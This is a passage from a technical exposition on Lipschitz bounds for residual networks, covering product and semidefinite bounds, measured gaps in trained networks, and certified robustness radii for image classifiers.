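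In the first variant, ResNet-D, A_2 has no negative entries. The features entering a block are also nonnegative because the previous block ends with a ReLU. The branch can therefore only subtract from them, and the largest feature grows by no more than the offsets add. By contrast, Zhang and Schaeffer saw the norm of the features grow tenfold every three or four residual layers in an ordinary residual network without batch normalisation. ResNet-D's limit on the size of the features does not limit the difference between two inputs. For perturbations, they prove only the product bound, with a factor of 1 + ‖A_1‖‖A_2‖ per block.

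The second variant, ResNet-S, sets A_2 to the transpose of A_1 and so does limit perturbations. Its block, before the final ReLU and apart from the offset b_2, computes

x − Aᵀ ReLU(Ax + b)

For two inputs, the ReLU acts on the difference as a diagonal matrix D with entries between 0 and 1, as in the repaired proof of Proposition 1. The block therefore multiplies the difference by I − AᵀDA. The matrix AᵀDA is symmetric, with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖A‖². If ‖A‖ is at most √2, the eigenvalues of I − AᵀDA lie between −1 and 1. The norm of a symmetric matrix is its largest absolute eigenvalue, so here the eigenvalues do limit growth, and no perturbation gets longer. The argument applies to each block separately, so it holds however much the weights change between blocks.

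Meunier and colleagues prove the same for any branch that is minus the gradient of a convex function, provided that h is at most 2/L. Such a branch has one-sided constant 0 or less, and if it pulls two points together only weakly, its outputs at those points differ little. Specifically, −δ·Δ is at least ‖Δ‖²/L, so the middle term of the squared length at least cancels the last.

Zhang and Schaeffer's deepest ResNet-S has 34 residual layers. If every ‖A‖ equals √2, the product bound gives a factor of 3 for each of these layers, or about 1.7 × 10^16 in total, while their theorem gives a factor of 1. The only other factors in their bound are 1 + ‖A‖ for each of the two layers that halve the resolution, assuming that the first and last layers have norm at most 1.

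The trained networks may not satisfy the theorem's conditions. Zhang and Schaeffer encouraged small norms with a penalty on the weights but did not enforce the limit of √2. They also kept batch normalisation in the blocks. Although they fixed the learned scale of the second normalisation at 1, that normalisation still divides each channel by its standard deviation, so the second matrix is generally no longer the transpose of the first.

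Their experiments do not show that the stronger theorem made the network more robust. The accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, are:

| Network | Clean images | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.05 | Another image added at 0.75 strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-D, 36 layers | 90.7 | 85.5 | 56.7 | 35.2 |
| ResNet-D, 72 layers | 91.8 | 87.0 | 61.7 | 40.3 |
| ResNet-S, 38 layers | 89.0 | 85.7 | 59.9 | 34.1 |

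The noise columns give the standard deviation of Gaussian noise. ResNet-S was slightly better than the 36-layer ResNet-D under noise and slightly worse with the added image. The 72-layer ResNet-D was better throughout, but ResNet-S has about half as many parameters as that network, so the comparison is uneven. Zhang and Schaeffer did not test adversarial perturbations, for which a worst-case theorem would matter most.

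### The cost of contraction

Contraction also brings images of different classes closer together. With a limit of 0.02, two images that start 10 apart end at most 0.2 apart. The final classifier can compensate with larger weights, but these enlarge perturbations equally. Robustness depends on how far apart the classes are compared with the size of a perturbation, and shrinking both by the same factor leaves this ratio unchanged.

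Strong contraction also makes training harder. The same limit of 0.02 applies to the gradient propagated back to the first block. Haber and Ruthotto call the contracting network in their example stable but unsuitable for learning, because it erases differences between features. They add that a moderate loss of these differences may help with noisy inputs.

Requiring only that perturbations not grow is milder than requiring them to shrink, but it can also lower accuracy. Meunier and colleagues trained networks with the symmetric weights of ResNet-S, but used a fixed step size h instead of the safe one, which depends on the norm of the weights. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 78.5% at h = 0.01, 82.2% at h = 0.1 and 85.1% at h = 1. Under a gradient-based attack with perturbations of Euclidean norm 36/255, it was 61.0%, 63.0% and 61.5%. Larger steps improved accuracy on clean images and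 hardly changed it under this attack, but a fixed step size removes the guarantee that no perturbation grows.

A classifier needs to damp perturbations only around each image, so the branch can still move the classes apart by pushing points apart somewhere between them. For example, take a single feature x with F(x) = x − x³ and h = 0.1, and let the sign of x decide the class. At x = 1 and x = −1, each block multiplies small perturbations by 0.8, so 27 blocks reduce them to 0.2% of their original size. At x = 0, each block multiplies them by 1.1, or about 13 over all 27 blocks. Inputs at 0.1 and −0.1 end up at about 0.82 and −0.82.

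Most inputs end up close to 1 or −1, where perturbations shrink, but a global analysis would show only growth because the branch's global one-sided constant is 1. A local one-sided constant can capture the shrinkage, but it has to hold over the whole region that the perturbation can reach. An input at 0.9 can tolerate a perturbation of 0.2, but the same perturbation can push an input at 0.1 across zero, after which the blocks move it toward the wrong class.

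## How far the bound lies above the growth that occurs

For a trained residual network of ordinary size, the product bound can exceed the largest measured growth by about 40 orders of magnitude. Blocks that shrink perturbations can explain part of this gap, but the bound is also loose for networks in which no block shrinks them.

### Where the slack comes from

The direction a block stretches most usually differs from one block to the next. For example, two blocks with h = 1 might have branches that multiply by diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1). The first block doubles the first feature, and the second block doubles the second. Each block has norm 2, so the product bound is 4, but the two blocks together multiply the size of every perturbation by only 2. With 27 features and 27 blocks that each double a different feature, the product bound is 1.3 × 10^8 and the true factor is still 2.

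Within a block, the lengths of the skip connection's and the branch's contributions rarely add in full. In the 90° rotation example, the branch's contribution is perpendicular to the perturbation. The relative gap between the bound on growth and the actual growth is greatest for small branches. With hL = 0.1, 27 blocks with perpendicular contributions lengthen a perturbation by a factor of 1.14, while the product bound allows a factor of 13.

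Using the norms inside a branch loosens the bound further, because ‖W_2‖‖W_1‖ is only an upper limit on L. Let W_1 = diag(10, 0.1) and W_2 = diag(0.1, 10). Positive factors pass through a ReLU unchanged, so the branch W_2 ReLU(W_1 x) equals ReLU(x), with L = 1. The product of the norms is 100, which gives the block a factor of 101 when the correct one is 2. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that rescaling the hidden units of any ReLU network can make the product of its norms arbitrarily large without changing what the network computes.

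A ReLU can also remove a perturbation entirely. In an example from Kuang and colleagues, y = ReLU(1000x) feeds into z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always zero. The product of the norms is 1,000,000, but the true Lipschitz constant is 0. If this function were a residual branch, the block would leave every perturbation unchanged, while the bound would allow growth by a factor of 1,000,001.

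The constant offsets drop out of the derivation of the bound, but they also affect the actual growth because they determine where each ReLU switches on. Suppose a branch has one input and 100 hidden units, each computing ReLU(x − b_i), and it adds the outputs of 50 units and subtracts the other 50. Both weight matrices have norm 10, so the bound on L is 100. If all the offsets b_i are equal, the outputs cancel and L is 0. If the added units switch on at x = 0 and the subtracted ones at x = 1, the slope between 0 and 1 is 50, so L is 50. Kuang and colleagues prove that L can vary over a range of this order when only the offsets change.

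Finally, a global Lipschitz constant covers inputs that never occur. The branch ReLU(50(x − 10)) has a global constant of 50, but if neither the clean nor the perturbed features reach 10, the branch outputs zero for both and adds nothing to the perturbation.

### Lower and upper bounds on the true constant

To measure the slack, one would like to compare the product bound with the true Lipschitz constant. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method for all networks is likely to exist. In practice, researchers bracket the constant with quantities that they can compute:

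| Quantity | Relation to the true constant |
|---|---|
| Growth under random noise | Lower bound, usually far too low |
| Growth under an attack | Lower bound |
| Largest Jacobian norm on data | Lower bound |
| True Lipschitz constant | |
| Semidefinite bound | Upper bound |
| Product bound | Upper bound, usually far too high |

The growth of any actual perturbation is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, which is the largest growth over all pairs of inputs. Adversarial perturbations usually grow more than noise, although an attack searches for a wrong label rather than the largest change in the features. The Jacobian norm bounds the growth of only very small perturbations. A larger perturbation can reach a steeper region that contains no data, so growth under an attack can exceed the largest Jacobian norm on the data.

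The choice of lower bound makes a moderate difference. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained a small fully connected network and compared the largest Jacobian norm at its training points with the largest growth between any two of those points. After 50,000 passes through the data, the largest norm was 19.4 and the largest growth was 8.8. Gradient ascent can also be used to search for steeper inputs, as Luo and colleagues did to check the constants of activation functions, but a search that stops at a local maximum still gives only a lower bound.

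### Measured gaps in trained networks

The largest measured gap for a residual network comes from Khromov and Singh. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet three times and computed the Jacobian norm for 200,000 training images. The product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the Jacobian norm. Even before training, the bound was around 10^27.

Modest overestimates at each step can compound into such a gap. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks with three convolutions each, and each convolution is followed by a batch normalisation. Khromov and Singh multiplied the norms of the convolutions and normalisations separately, which makes 96 norms in the branches. Overestimating each norm by an average factor of about 2.6 produces a total factor of about 10^40. Folding each normalisation into its convolution would probably have reduced the overestimate.

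The true Lipschitz constant could still be far above the Jacobian norms on the data. Khromov and Singh looked for larger norms in a trained ResNet-18 by averaging pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms and computing the norms at the averages. These were higher than for ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two. In another test, on CIFAR-10, evaluating the Jacobian at adversarially perturbed images raised the lower bound only slightly. These results make a much larger true constant less plausible, but they don't rule it out, because the searches covered a tiny part of the input space.

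In two dimensions, a nearly complete search is possible. Khromov and Singh trained a classifier with two hidden layers on 45 points from three overlapping classes, then computed the Jacobian norm at a million points across the plane. The largest norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 anywhere in the square they searched. Doubling the width of the square did not change the overall maximum. The product bound was 389.1, which is 2.7 times that maximum. The norm was largest near the boundaries between classes, which ran close to the training points. In this network, therefore, nearly all of the slack came from multiplying the norms rather than from inputs far from the data.

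Changes in the product bound can also be a poor guide to changes in the largest Jacobian norm. Khromov and Singh fitted trends to both quantities in ResNet-50 from epoch 60 onward (an epoch is one pass through the training data). These trends imply that by epoch 90 the product bound had risen about 19-fold, while the largest Jacobian norm had risen by about 22%. The two do move together in some experiments. When Khromov and Singh trained plain convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, both rose with width until the network was just large enough to fit its training data, and then fell.

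For plain networks, Kuang and colleagues cite earlier results in which the product bound was too high by factors ranging from 100 to more than 10^20. Virmaux and Scaman refined the bound for fully connected networks, sometimes lowering it by a factor of 8. Their bounds for image networks such as AlexNet remained extremely large, and they did not determine whether the true constants were similarly large.

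### The error amplification effect

These studies compare a network's input with its output. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) instead followed perturbations from layer to layer through Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier without skip connections. At each layer they divided the size of the change in the features by the size of the clean features, and averaged the result over 30 adversarial images.

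Liao and colleagues first trained a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the perturbation before the classifier receives the image. For adversarial images with changes of up to 16 brightness levels per pixel, it reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. Layer measurements showed that accuracy did not improve because the remaining perturbation, though small at the input, grew steadily through the layers. At the top, it was much larger than the change caused by random noise and close to that caused by the original attack. Liao and colleagues called this the error amplification effect.

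They then trained the denoiser to restore the classifier's final scores instead of the pixels. Accuracy on the same adversarial images rose to 69.2%, and the change at the top layer fell to nearly that caused by random noise. However, the denoised images were further from the originals in pixel values than the adversarial images were. The direction of a perturbation evidently mattered more than its size, as expected if the network strongly amplifies only a few directions.

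The attacks did not account for the denoiser, so the 69.2% does not measure robustness against an attacker who knows about it. The measurements also differ from the amplification factors in the product bound, because a relative change can grow either when the perturbation gets larger or when the clean features get smaller. The experiment is good evidence that adversarial perturbations grow gradually through a network and much more than random ones, but it does not show how close any network comes to its bound.

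### Semidefinite bounds

One way to tighten the bound is to use more of what we know about ReLU. Consider

ReLU(3x + a) − ReLU(2x + b)

If we use only the fact that ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, the slopes of the two terms could add up to 5, and the product of the matrix norms gives 5.1. But a ReLU's slope is never negative, so subtracting the second term can only reduce an increase in the first, and the difference can't change faster than 3 per unit of x. LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) applies this reasoning to every hidden unit of a network at once.

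For a residual block with branch W_2 ReLU(W_1 x), let Δx be the difference between two inputs. Write Δv = W_1 Δx for the difference before the ReLU and Δφ for the difference after it. Each entry of Δφ is the matching entry of Δv times a number between 0 and 1, so

Δφ_i (Δv_i − Δφ_i) ≥ 0

for every hidden unit i. Now suppose that we can find weights t_i ≥ 0 and a number ρ such that

‖Δx + hW_2 Δφ‖² + 2 Σ t_i Δφ_i (Δv_i − Δφ_i) ≤ ρ² ‖Δx‖²

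for all vectors Δx and Δφ, even those that no ReLU could produce. For differences that a ReLU does produce, the sum is not negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. The block therefore amplifies no perturbation by more than ρ.

Both sides are quadratic, so one can check the inequality by testing whether a certain matrix has any positive eigenvalues. Finding the smallest ρ is then a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem with reliable solvers. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) states the condition for plain networks of any depth, where the term Δx on the left disappears. It allows one weight per hidden unit and no terms that couple different units, because the original condition included such terms and later work found counterexamples to it.

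The block x − ReLU(x) shows the benefit for residual networks. Its product bound is 2. With h = 1, W_1 = 1, W_2 = −1 and t = 1, the left side becomes

(Δx − Δφ)² + 2Δφ(Δx − Δφ) = Δx² − Δφ²

which is at most Δx². So ρ = 1, which is the exact constant, since negative inputs pass through unchanged. Unlike the product bound, the semidefinite condition keeps the sign of the branch. Setting every t_i to 1 also recovers Zhang and Schaeffer's theorem for ResNet-S, whose blocks compute x − Aᵀ ReLU(Ax + b). The left side is then

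‖Δx‖² + ‖AᵀΔφ‖² − 2‖Δφ‖²

and ρ = 1 works whenever ‖A‖ is at most √2.

For any block of this form, giving all hidden units the same suitable weight already yields ρ = 1 + h‖W_2‖‖W_1‖, so the best semidefinite bound is never worse than the product bound. But multiplying the values of ρ for separate blocks ignores how the directions they amplify line up. If one block applies a ReLU branch to the first feature and another applies one to the second, each has ρ = 2 and the product is 4. A single semidefinite program for both blocks gives the correct value of 2.

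### What the extra computation achieves

Part of the improvement comes from rescaling the hidden units, which is simpler than the semidefinite condition. If all hidden units in a layer share one weight and we use only the fact that activations are 1-Lipschitz, the program for a plain network splits into one problem per layer. Abdeen and colleagues show that the solution for each layer is its squared spectral norm, which gives the product bound again. Separate weights for each unit can undo unfavourable scaling like that of diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), but so can rescaling the units directly to minimise the product of the norms.

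Kuang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a three-layer ReLU network of width 100 trained on handwritten digits:

| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

ECLipsE, a successor to LipSDP, splits the large semidefinite condition into a sequence of smaller ones, one per layer. Kuang and colleagues expected LipSDP to take several times longer on this network. Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. They report that the rescaled product bound was almost as good as the semidefinite bounds for networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts each weight's learning rate.

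Semidefinite methods of this kind use only the slopes of the activations, so their bounds must hold for the worst possible offsets. For the branch with 100 hidden units, they can't give a bound below 50, even if the actual offsets are equal and the true constant is 0. In a deep network this slack can multiply from layer to layer, as it does in the product bound.

Size is a more immediate obstacle. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) write in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* that the best implementations can handle shallow networks with hundreds of units in each hidden layer. In their tests, LipSDP handled nine hidden layers of 64 units (576 in total) within 60 seconds. In an image network, a single layer with 64 channels and 56 by 56 pixels has 200,704 activations. Abdeen and colleagues note that the computation in the semidefinite step of their training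 method grows with the cube of the number of activations. At that rate, this layer would take about 40 million times as long as 576 units.

Abdeen and colleagues reduce the computation by projecting the conditions onto random low-dimensional subspaces, and apply the method to networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But a matrix inequality that holds on a random subspace can fail in other directions, so the projected conditions alone do not prove a bound.

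### Exact and local constants

A ReLU network is linear on any region where no unit switches on or off. Exact methods use this property to search over the patterns of active and inactive units. One such method, LipMIP, turns the search into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A network with n hidden units has up to 2^n patterns. Solvers can exclude most of them without checking each one, but the running time can still grow exponentially.

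Nazarov and colleagues compared LipMIP, LipSDP and random sampling on untrained plain networks with layers of 64 units. Within 60 seconds, LipMIP handled three hidden layers, LipSDP nine and sampling eleven. Where LipMIP gave an exact answer, the estimate from 50,000 samples was close to it, while LipSDP's was substantially too high. But sampling gives only a lower bound, so it can't replace the other methods when one needs a guarantee.

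For one network trained to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, Nazarov and colleagues report that the LipSDP bound was "at least 356% higher". They appear to compare it with a sampled value, because LipMIP did not finish. If so, LipSDP overestimated the constant by at most 356%. Part of the difference could also come from comparing a bound for all inputs with a constant for a limited region.

Restricting the region of inputs can make an upper bound much tighter. Suppose a hidden unit receives −3 at the clean input, and no allowed perturbation can change this value by more than 2.5. The unit then stays inactive, and one can delete its row from W_1 and its column from W_2 before computing the norms. A unit that stays active is linear, so one can combine it exactly with the layers around it. Only units that might switch need a worst-case treatment. Local methods find these units by carrying an interval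 or a similar range for each unit through the network.

According to Kuang and colleagues, one can compute local constants to any desired accuracy in polynomial time when the region is small enough, but the ranges become uninformative when the region is large. This is a serious limitation for a deep residual network, because the range of possible features may widen at each block even if the input perturbation is small. Once most units might switch, the local bound is little better than the global one.

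### Growth in random networks

Averages are easier to calculate than worst cases if the weights are random. Suppose that a residual block has n features and two n×n weight matrices, whose entries are independent, symmetric around zero and of variance 1/n. For a fixed input and a fixed small perturbation, W_1 preserves the squared length on average, the ReLU removes half of it, and W_2 preserves the rest on average. As in the earlier model with random rotations, the branch's output is on average perpendicular to the perturbation, so the squared length grows on average by

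1 + h²/2

per block. With h = 1, the root-mean-square growth over 27 blocks is about 240. In a wide layer with normally distributed weights, the spectral norm of each matrix is close to 2, so each block's factor in the product bound is about 5 and the whole bound is about 7 × 10^18.

By the same calculation, a plain layer ReLU(Wx) with weight variance 1/n halves the perturbation's squared length on average, so after 27 layers the perturbation shrinks to about 0.009% of its original length. Doubling the variance keeps the plain network's average squared growth at 1 but raises the residual network's root-mean-square growth to about 2.8 million. Whether depth increases or decreases the average growth therefore depends on both the initial scale of the weights and the skip connections.

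Such averages describe a perturbation chosen independently of the weights. An attacker chooses the perturbation after the weights are fixed, so the averages do not settle what an attacker can do to a trained network. Training also changes the weights and can reverse the effect of depth. Khromov and Singh measured this in plain networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units, which classified short digit-like signals. The largest Jacobian norm on the data fell roughly as depth^−2.5 before training but rose roughly as depth² after training. The product bound rose with depth in both cases, slowly before training and roughly as depth^3.3 afterwards.

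### Training against the product bound

A network usually has many sets of weights that compute nearly the same function, and some have a much smaller product bound than others. The blocks with branches diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) together compute 2x and have a bound of 4. If both branches instead multiply by √2 − 1, the network still computes 2x, but each block has a factor of √2 and the bound is exactly 2. The ordinary training loss is the same for both sets of weights, but adding the bound to it as a penalty favors the second.

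Kuang and colleagues prove a related result for deep linear networks without skip connections. If the weight matrices multiply to the identity, the product of their norms is at least 1, and it equals 1 exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally. Minimising the product while keeping the function fixed therefore makes the bound equal to the actual growth. This isn't guaranteed for nonlinear networks, but Kuang and colleagues expect the product bound to become much tighter if training penalises it.

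To test this, they minimised the usual loss plus μ times the product bound. They periodically multiplied μ by the ratio of the bound to its target, so the penalty rose when the bound was too high and fell when it was too low. They also replaced each ReLU with a pair of outputs, cos v and sin v. Their slopes are −sin v and cos v, whose squares add to 1, so the activation preserves the length of every very small perturbation and no unit can block a direction. Pairing the two functions also makes separate offsets unnecessary, because a shifted sine wave is a weighted sum of a sine and a cosine.

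On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they compared these networks with four architectures designed to satisfy a Lipschitz limit, at ten limits from 10 to 100. Their networks had the lowest training loss at seven of the limits, and a residual design from Meunier and colleagues did best at the three tightest. Ordinary ReLU networks trained with the same penalty did poorly at tight limits. Their loss was about ten times that of the residual design at a limit of 10, but lower than that of all four architectures at the three loosest limits.

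The comparison measures the slack only indirectly. If a method overestimates the Lipschitz constant, it must keep the network flatter than the limit requires, which should raise the training loss. The new activation could also have lowered the loss for other reasons, since the ReLU networks did worse with the same penalty. The differences had little effect on accuracy on new digits, which was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit.

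## From bounded growth to a guaranteed radius

We can turn a limit on how far the class scores move into a guarantee about the prediction by comparing it with the margin, which is the highest class score minus the second highest. If no allowed perturbation can reduce the margin to zero, the prediction stays the same.

Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the map from the input image to the vector of class scores. For a residual network, one valid choice is the product bound's growth factor, multiplied by the norms of the layers before the first block and after the last. A perturbation δ then moves the score vector by at most L‖δ‖. To change the prediction, some rival score has to catch up with the highest one. The shortest move that achieves this lowers the highest score by half the margin and raises the rival by the same amount. For a margin m, its Euclidean length is

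√((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2

so the prediction cannot change as long as

‖δ‖ < m / (√2 L)

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved the certificate in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). The right-hand side is a certified radius, and it can equal the exact distance to the nearest tie. For example, if the two class scores are the two features of the input, then L = 1 and the input (2, 0) has a margin of 2. Its certified radius is √2, which is also its distance from the nearest tie, (1, 1). The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so a misclassified image can also have a large certified radius.

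### Bounding score differences

Only differences between scores matter for the prediction, and a bound on all the scores together can greatly overestimate how fast those differences change. For example, a model with two features a and b might have class scores 10a + b and 10a − b. Changing a shifts both scores equally, so it never affects the prediction. At a = 0 and b = 1 the margin is 2, and the nearest tie is at b = 0, a distance of 1. The score vector has Lipschitz constant L = 14.1, so the certificate gives a radius of only 0.1. The difference between the scores is 2b, which has Lipschitz constant 2, and dividing the margin by this constant gives the correct radius of 1.

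*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) describes both options. The first adds the Lipschitz constants of the two scores, which assumes that the highest score falls as fast as it can while the rival rises as fast as it can. The second bounds the constant of their difference directly and is never worse than the first. If the constants are computed exactly, the second is also never worse than the √2 formula, because the difference between any two scores has a constant of at most √2 L.

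Bounding every pair can take a lot of computation, since 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) lists this as a limitation when training with many classes or very deep networks. Tsuzuku and colleagues have a cheaper version for networks that end in a linear layer. If w_i is the row of weights for class i, the difference between scores c and j has a constant of at most

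L_sub ‖w_c − w_j‖

where L_sub covers everything before the last layer. In a residual network, one calculates the product bound once and then needs only the lengths of the weight differences.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, also bounded the difference between two class scores, but only near the image. Suppose this difference is m at the image and its gradient norm is at most G within a radius R. The difference then cannot reach zero within the smaller of R and m/G, which is the certified radius. A larger R covers more perturbations but may raise G, so one picks the R that gives the largest certified radius. With several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest one found for any of them. The result is exact for linear classifiers. In networks with one hidden layer, their local constants were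 up to 8 times smaller than those obtained by adding the global constants for each score. The method extends to more layers in principle, but the computation grows quickly because it has to treat almost every path through the network separately.

### A margin of 2

The 27-block examples from earlier show what the certificate requires of a residual network. Suppose that the first and last layers have norm 1, every branch has L_k = 1, and the margin is 2:

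| Network | L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1 | 1.41 |
| h = 1/27 | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| h = 0.1 | 13 | 0.11 |
| h = 1 | 2^27 ≈ 1.3 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^−8 |

A common test radius for small colour images is 36/255, or about 0.14. The first two networks pass this test easily, and the third just misses it. To certify 0.14 at a margin of 2, L can be at most about 10, so each of the 27 blocks may enlarge a perturbation by at most 9%. The last network's certificate is useless because its radius is smaller than 0.004, the Euclidean length of a change of one brightness level in one entry of an 8-bit image.

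A small L with a large margin proves robustness, but a large upper bound on L leaves open whether the network is vulnerable. A guaranteed radius of 10^−8 therefore does not mean that an attack of that size exists.

Proving that a network is vulnerable requires an actual adversarial perturbation. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured both certified radii and the sizes of adversarial perturbations they found for an ordinary network that classifies handwritten digits. The median certified radius was 0.012, and the median perturbation size was 0.97, about 80 times larger. For a given image, the smallest successful perturbation lies between the certified radius and the size of the smallest one found.

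A successful attack also gives a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant L. If a perturbation of norm r changes a prediction that had margin m, L is at least m/(√2 r). For example, if the margin is 2 and the perturbation has norm 0.1, L is at least 14.

### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying all class scores by 10 multiplies both L and the margin by 10, but doesn't change the predictions, the certified radii or the effect of any attack. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing the scores by L therefore turns any network with a finite Lipschitz constant into a 1-Lipschitz network with the same predictions. In the last row of the table, dividing the scores by 2^27 reduces L to 1 and the margin to 1.5 × 10^−8, so the certified radius is still 10^−8.

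A small Lipschitz constant L alone therefore does not show that a network is robust; the useful quantity is the ratio of the margin to L. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) states the common expectation that networks with smaller constants are more robust, but this is justified only if the margins do not shrink in proportion.

Ordinary training also changes the scale for reasons unrelated to robustness. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, keeps falling as the scores of correctly classified images grow. Béthune and colleagues give an example with two inputs, −1 and 1, from different classes, and a single score Wx whose sign decides the class. The loss approaches zero only as W goes to infinity, which also makes the Lipschitz constant |W| infinitely large. But for any positive W, the boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from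 both inputs. In a test on handwritten digits, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while accuracy on new digits stayed at about 99%. Comparing L between two networks, or two stages of training, can be misleading unless one also compares the margins.

### Limits on each pixel

Many attacks limit the maximum norm, so that each entry of the image may change by at most some amount η. If all n entries change by η, the Euclidean length is η√n. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 entries, so a budget of 8/255 (eight brightness levels) allows a Euclidean length of

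(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74

This is about 12 times the test radius of 36/255. Even the network with L = 1 and a margin of 2 falls short, since its radius of 1.41 covers only 6.5 brightness levels per entry. A certified radius of 36/255 covers about 0.65 of a level per entry, less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.

Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a digit classifier to have large certified radii and reached a median Euclidean radius of 1.02. For an image with 784 pixels, this guarantees robustness to changes of up to 0.036 per pixel. They compared it with an earlier method, designed for the maximum norm, that could certify changes of up to 0.1 per pixel for more than 94% of images with the same architecture. Converting in the other direction also weakens the guarantee. A perturbation concentrated on one pixel has the same Euclidean and maximum norm, so a guarantee for changes of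 up to 0.1 per pixel ensures a Euclidean radius of only 0.1.

One can avoid the conversion by measuring everything in the maximum norm from the start. Luo and colleagues prove a general certificate for the p-norm (the pth root of the sum of the entries' absolute values raised to the power p), with radius

m / (2^(1−1/p) L_p)

where L_p is the Lipschitz constant when one measures both the input and the scores in that norm. At p = 2 the factor is √2. For the maximum norm it is 2, because one score can fall by the full amount while another rises by the full amount. The product bound still works, since its derivation needs only the triangle inequality, but each matrix norm becomes the largest row sum of absolute values instead of the spectral norm.

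### Are Lipschitz constants too blunt?

Hein and Andriushchenko argued against global constants. They described an ideal robust classifier as nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. A global constant then reflects only the steepness of the transitions. For example, suppose a score is −1 below x = −0.01, 1 above x = 0.01, and linear with slope 100 in between. At x = 1, the global constant certifies a radius of 0.01, while a local constant certifies 0.99 because the score is flat until the transition.

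Leino and colleagues replied that one can choose a different score with the same predictions. Here g(x) = x has L = 1 and certifies a radius of 1 at x = 1. They proved that if local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, some classifier with the same predictions on those points has a global constant that certifies them at the same radius. The construction works because certified points of different classes must be more than 2ε apart, which leaves room for a score that rises steadily with distance from the boundary. They acknowledge that training may not find such a classifier, and that an upper bound on its constant may still be too loose to certify anything.

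In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) were mainly concerned with how loose computed bounds are. They accept that the certificate is valid and show how strong it could be. If points of different classes are always more than c apart, a score with Lipschitz constant 2/c can classify them all correctly and withstand any perturbation smaller than c/2. The score equals 1 or −1 at each data point, depending on the class, and its magnitude falls steadily to zero at a distance of c/2. In CIFAR-10, 95% of images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, which would allow a radius of 2.29, or 16 times 36/255. They add that this score would probably do poorly on new images.

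They dispute the step from the weights to L. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the maximum norm, the first layer has norm 1 and the second has norm 2, so the product is 2. Huster and colleagues proved that no ReLU network without skip connections can compute |x| with a smaller product. By the same theorem, the product for a zigzag whose slope switches n times between 1 and −1 is at least n + 1, although the true constant is 1. A skip connection does not remove the problem. A residual block can compute |x| as x + 2 ReLU(−x), but the branch has L_k = 2, so the block's factor in the product bound is 3.

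They extend their limit to the Euclidean norm by claiming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its maximum-norm equivalent. This is false for a column of two ones, which has a spectral norm of √2 and a maximum-norm equivalent of 1. For a network that computes |x| with a single hidden layer, one can still show directly that the product of the spectral norms is also at least 2.

In Huster and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, penalising the product of the norms at first enlarged the certified region. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates, on both training and new images. This suggests that the networks could not fit the data well enough under the penalty, as the theorem would predict, though it could also reflect difficulties in training. The researchers called for networks that can represent any function with a given Lipschitz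 constant and whose bound matches that constant.

Béthune and colleagues argue that limiting L need not make a classifier less accurate. For almost any division of the inputs into two classes, the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is a 1-Lipschitz score that gives the same predictions. For a single score with L = 1, the certified radius is the score's absolute value, which here is exactly the distance to the boundary. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which shows how flexible the boundary can be. This result concerns only accuracy, since a network can fit every label and still have tiny margins.

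Huster and colleagues' remark about "representational limitations" is compatible with the position of Béthune and colleagues, who quote it as a misconception. Huster and colleagues' theorem concerns products of norms in ReLU networks, while Béthune and colleagues replace ReLU with an activation that sorts pairs of features. Sorting x and −x gives |x| as the larger value, and the layers before and after the sort both have norm 1 in the maximum norm. Such networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz score as closely as desired with a product of norms no larger than 1, which is largely what Huster and colleagues asked for.

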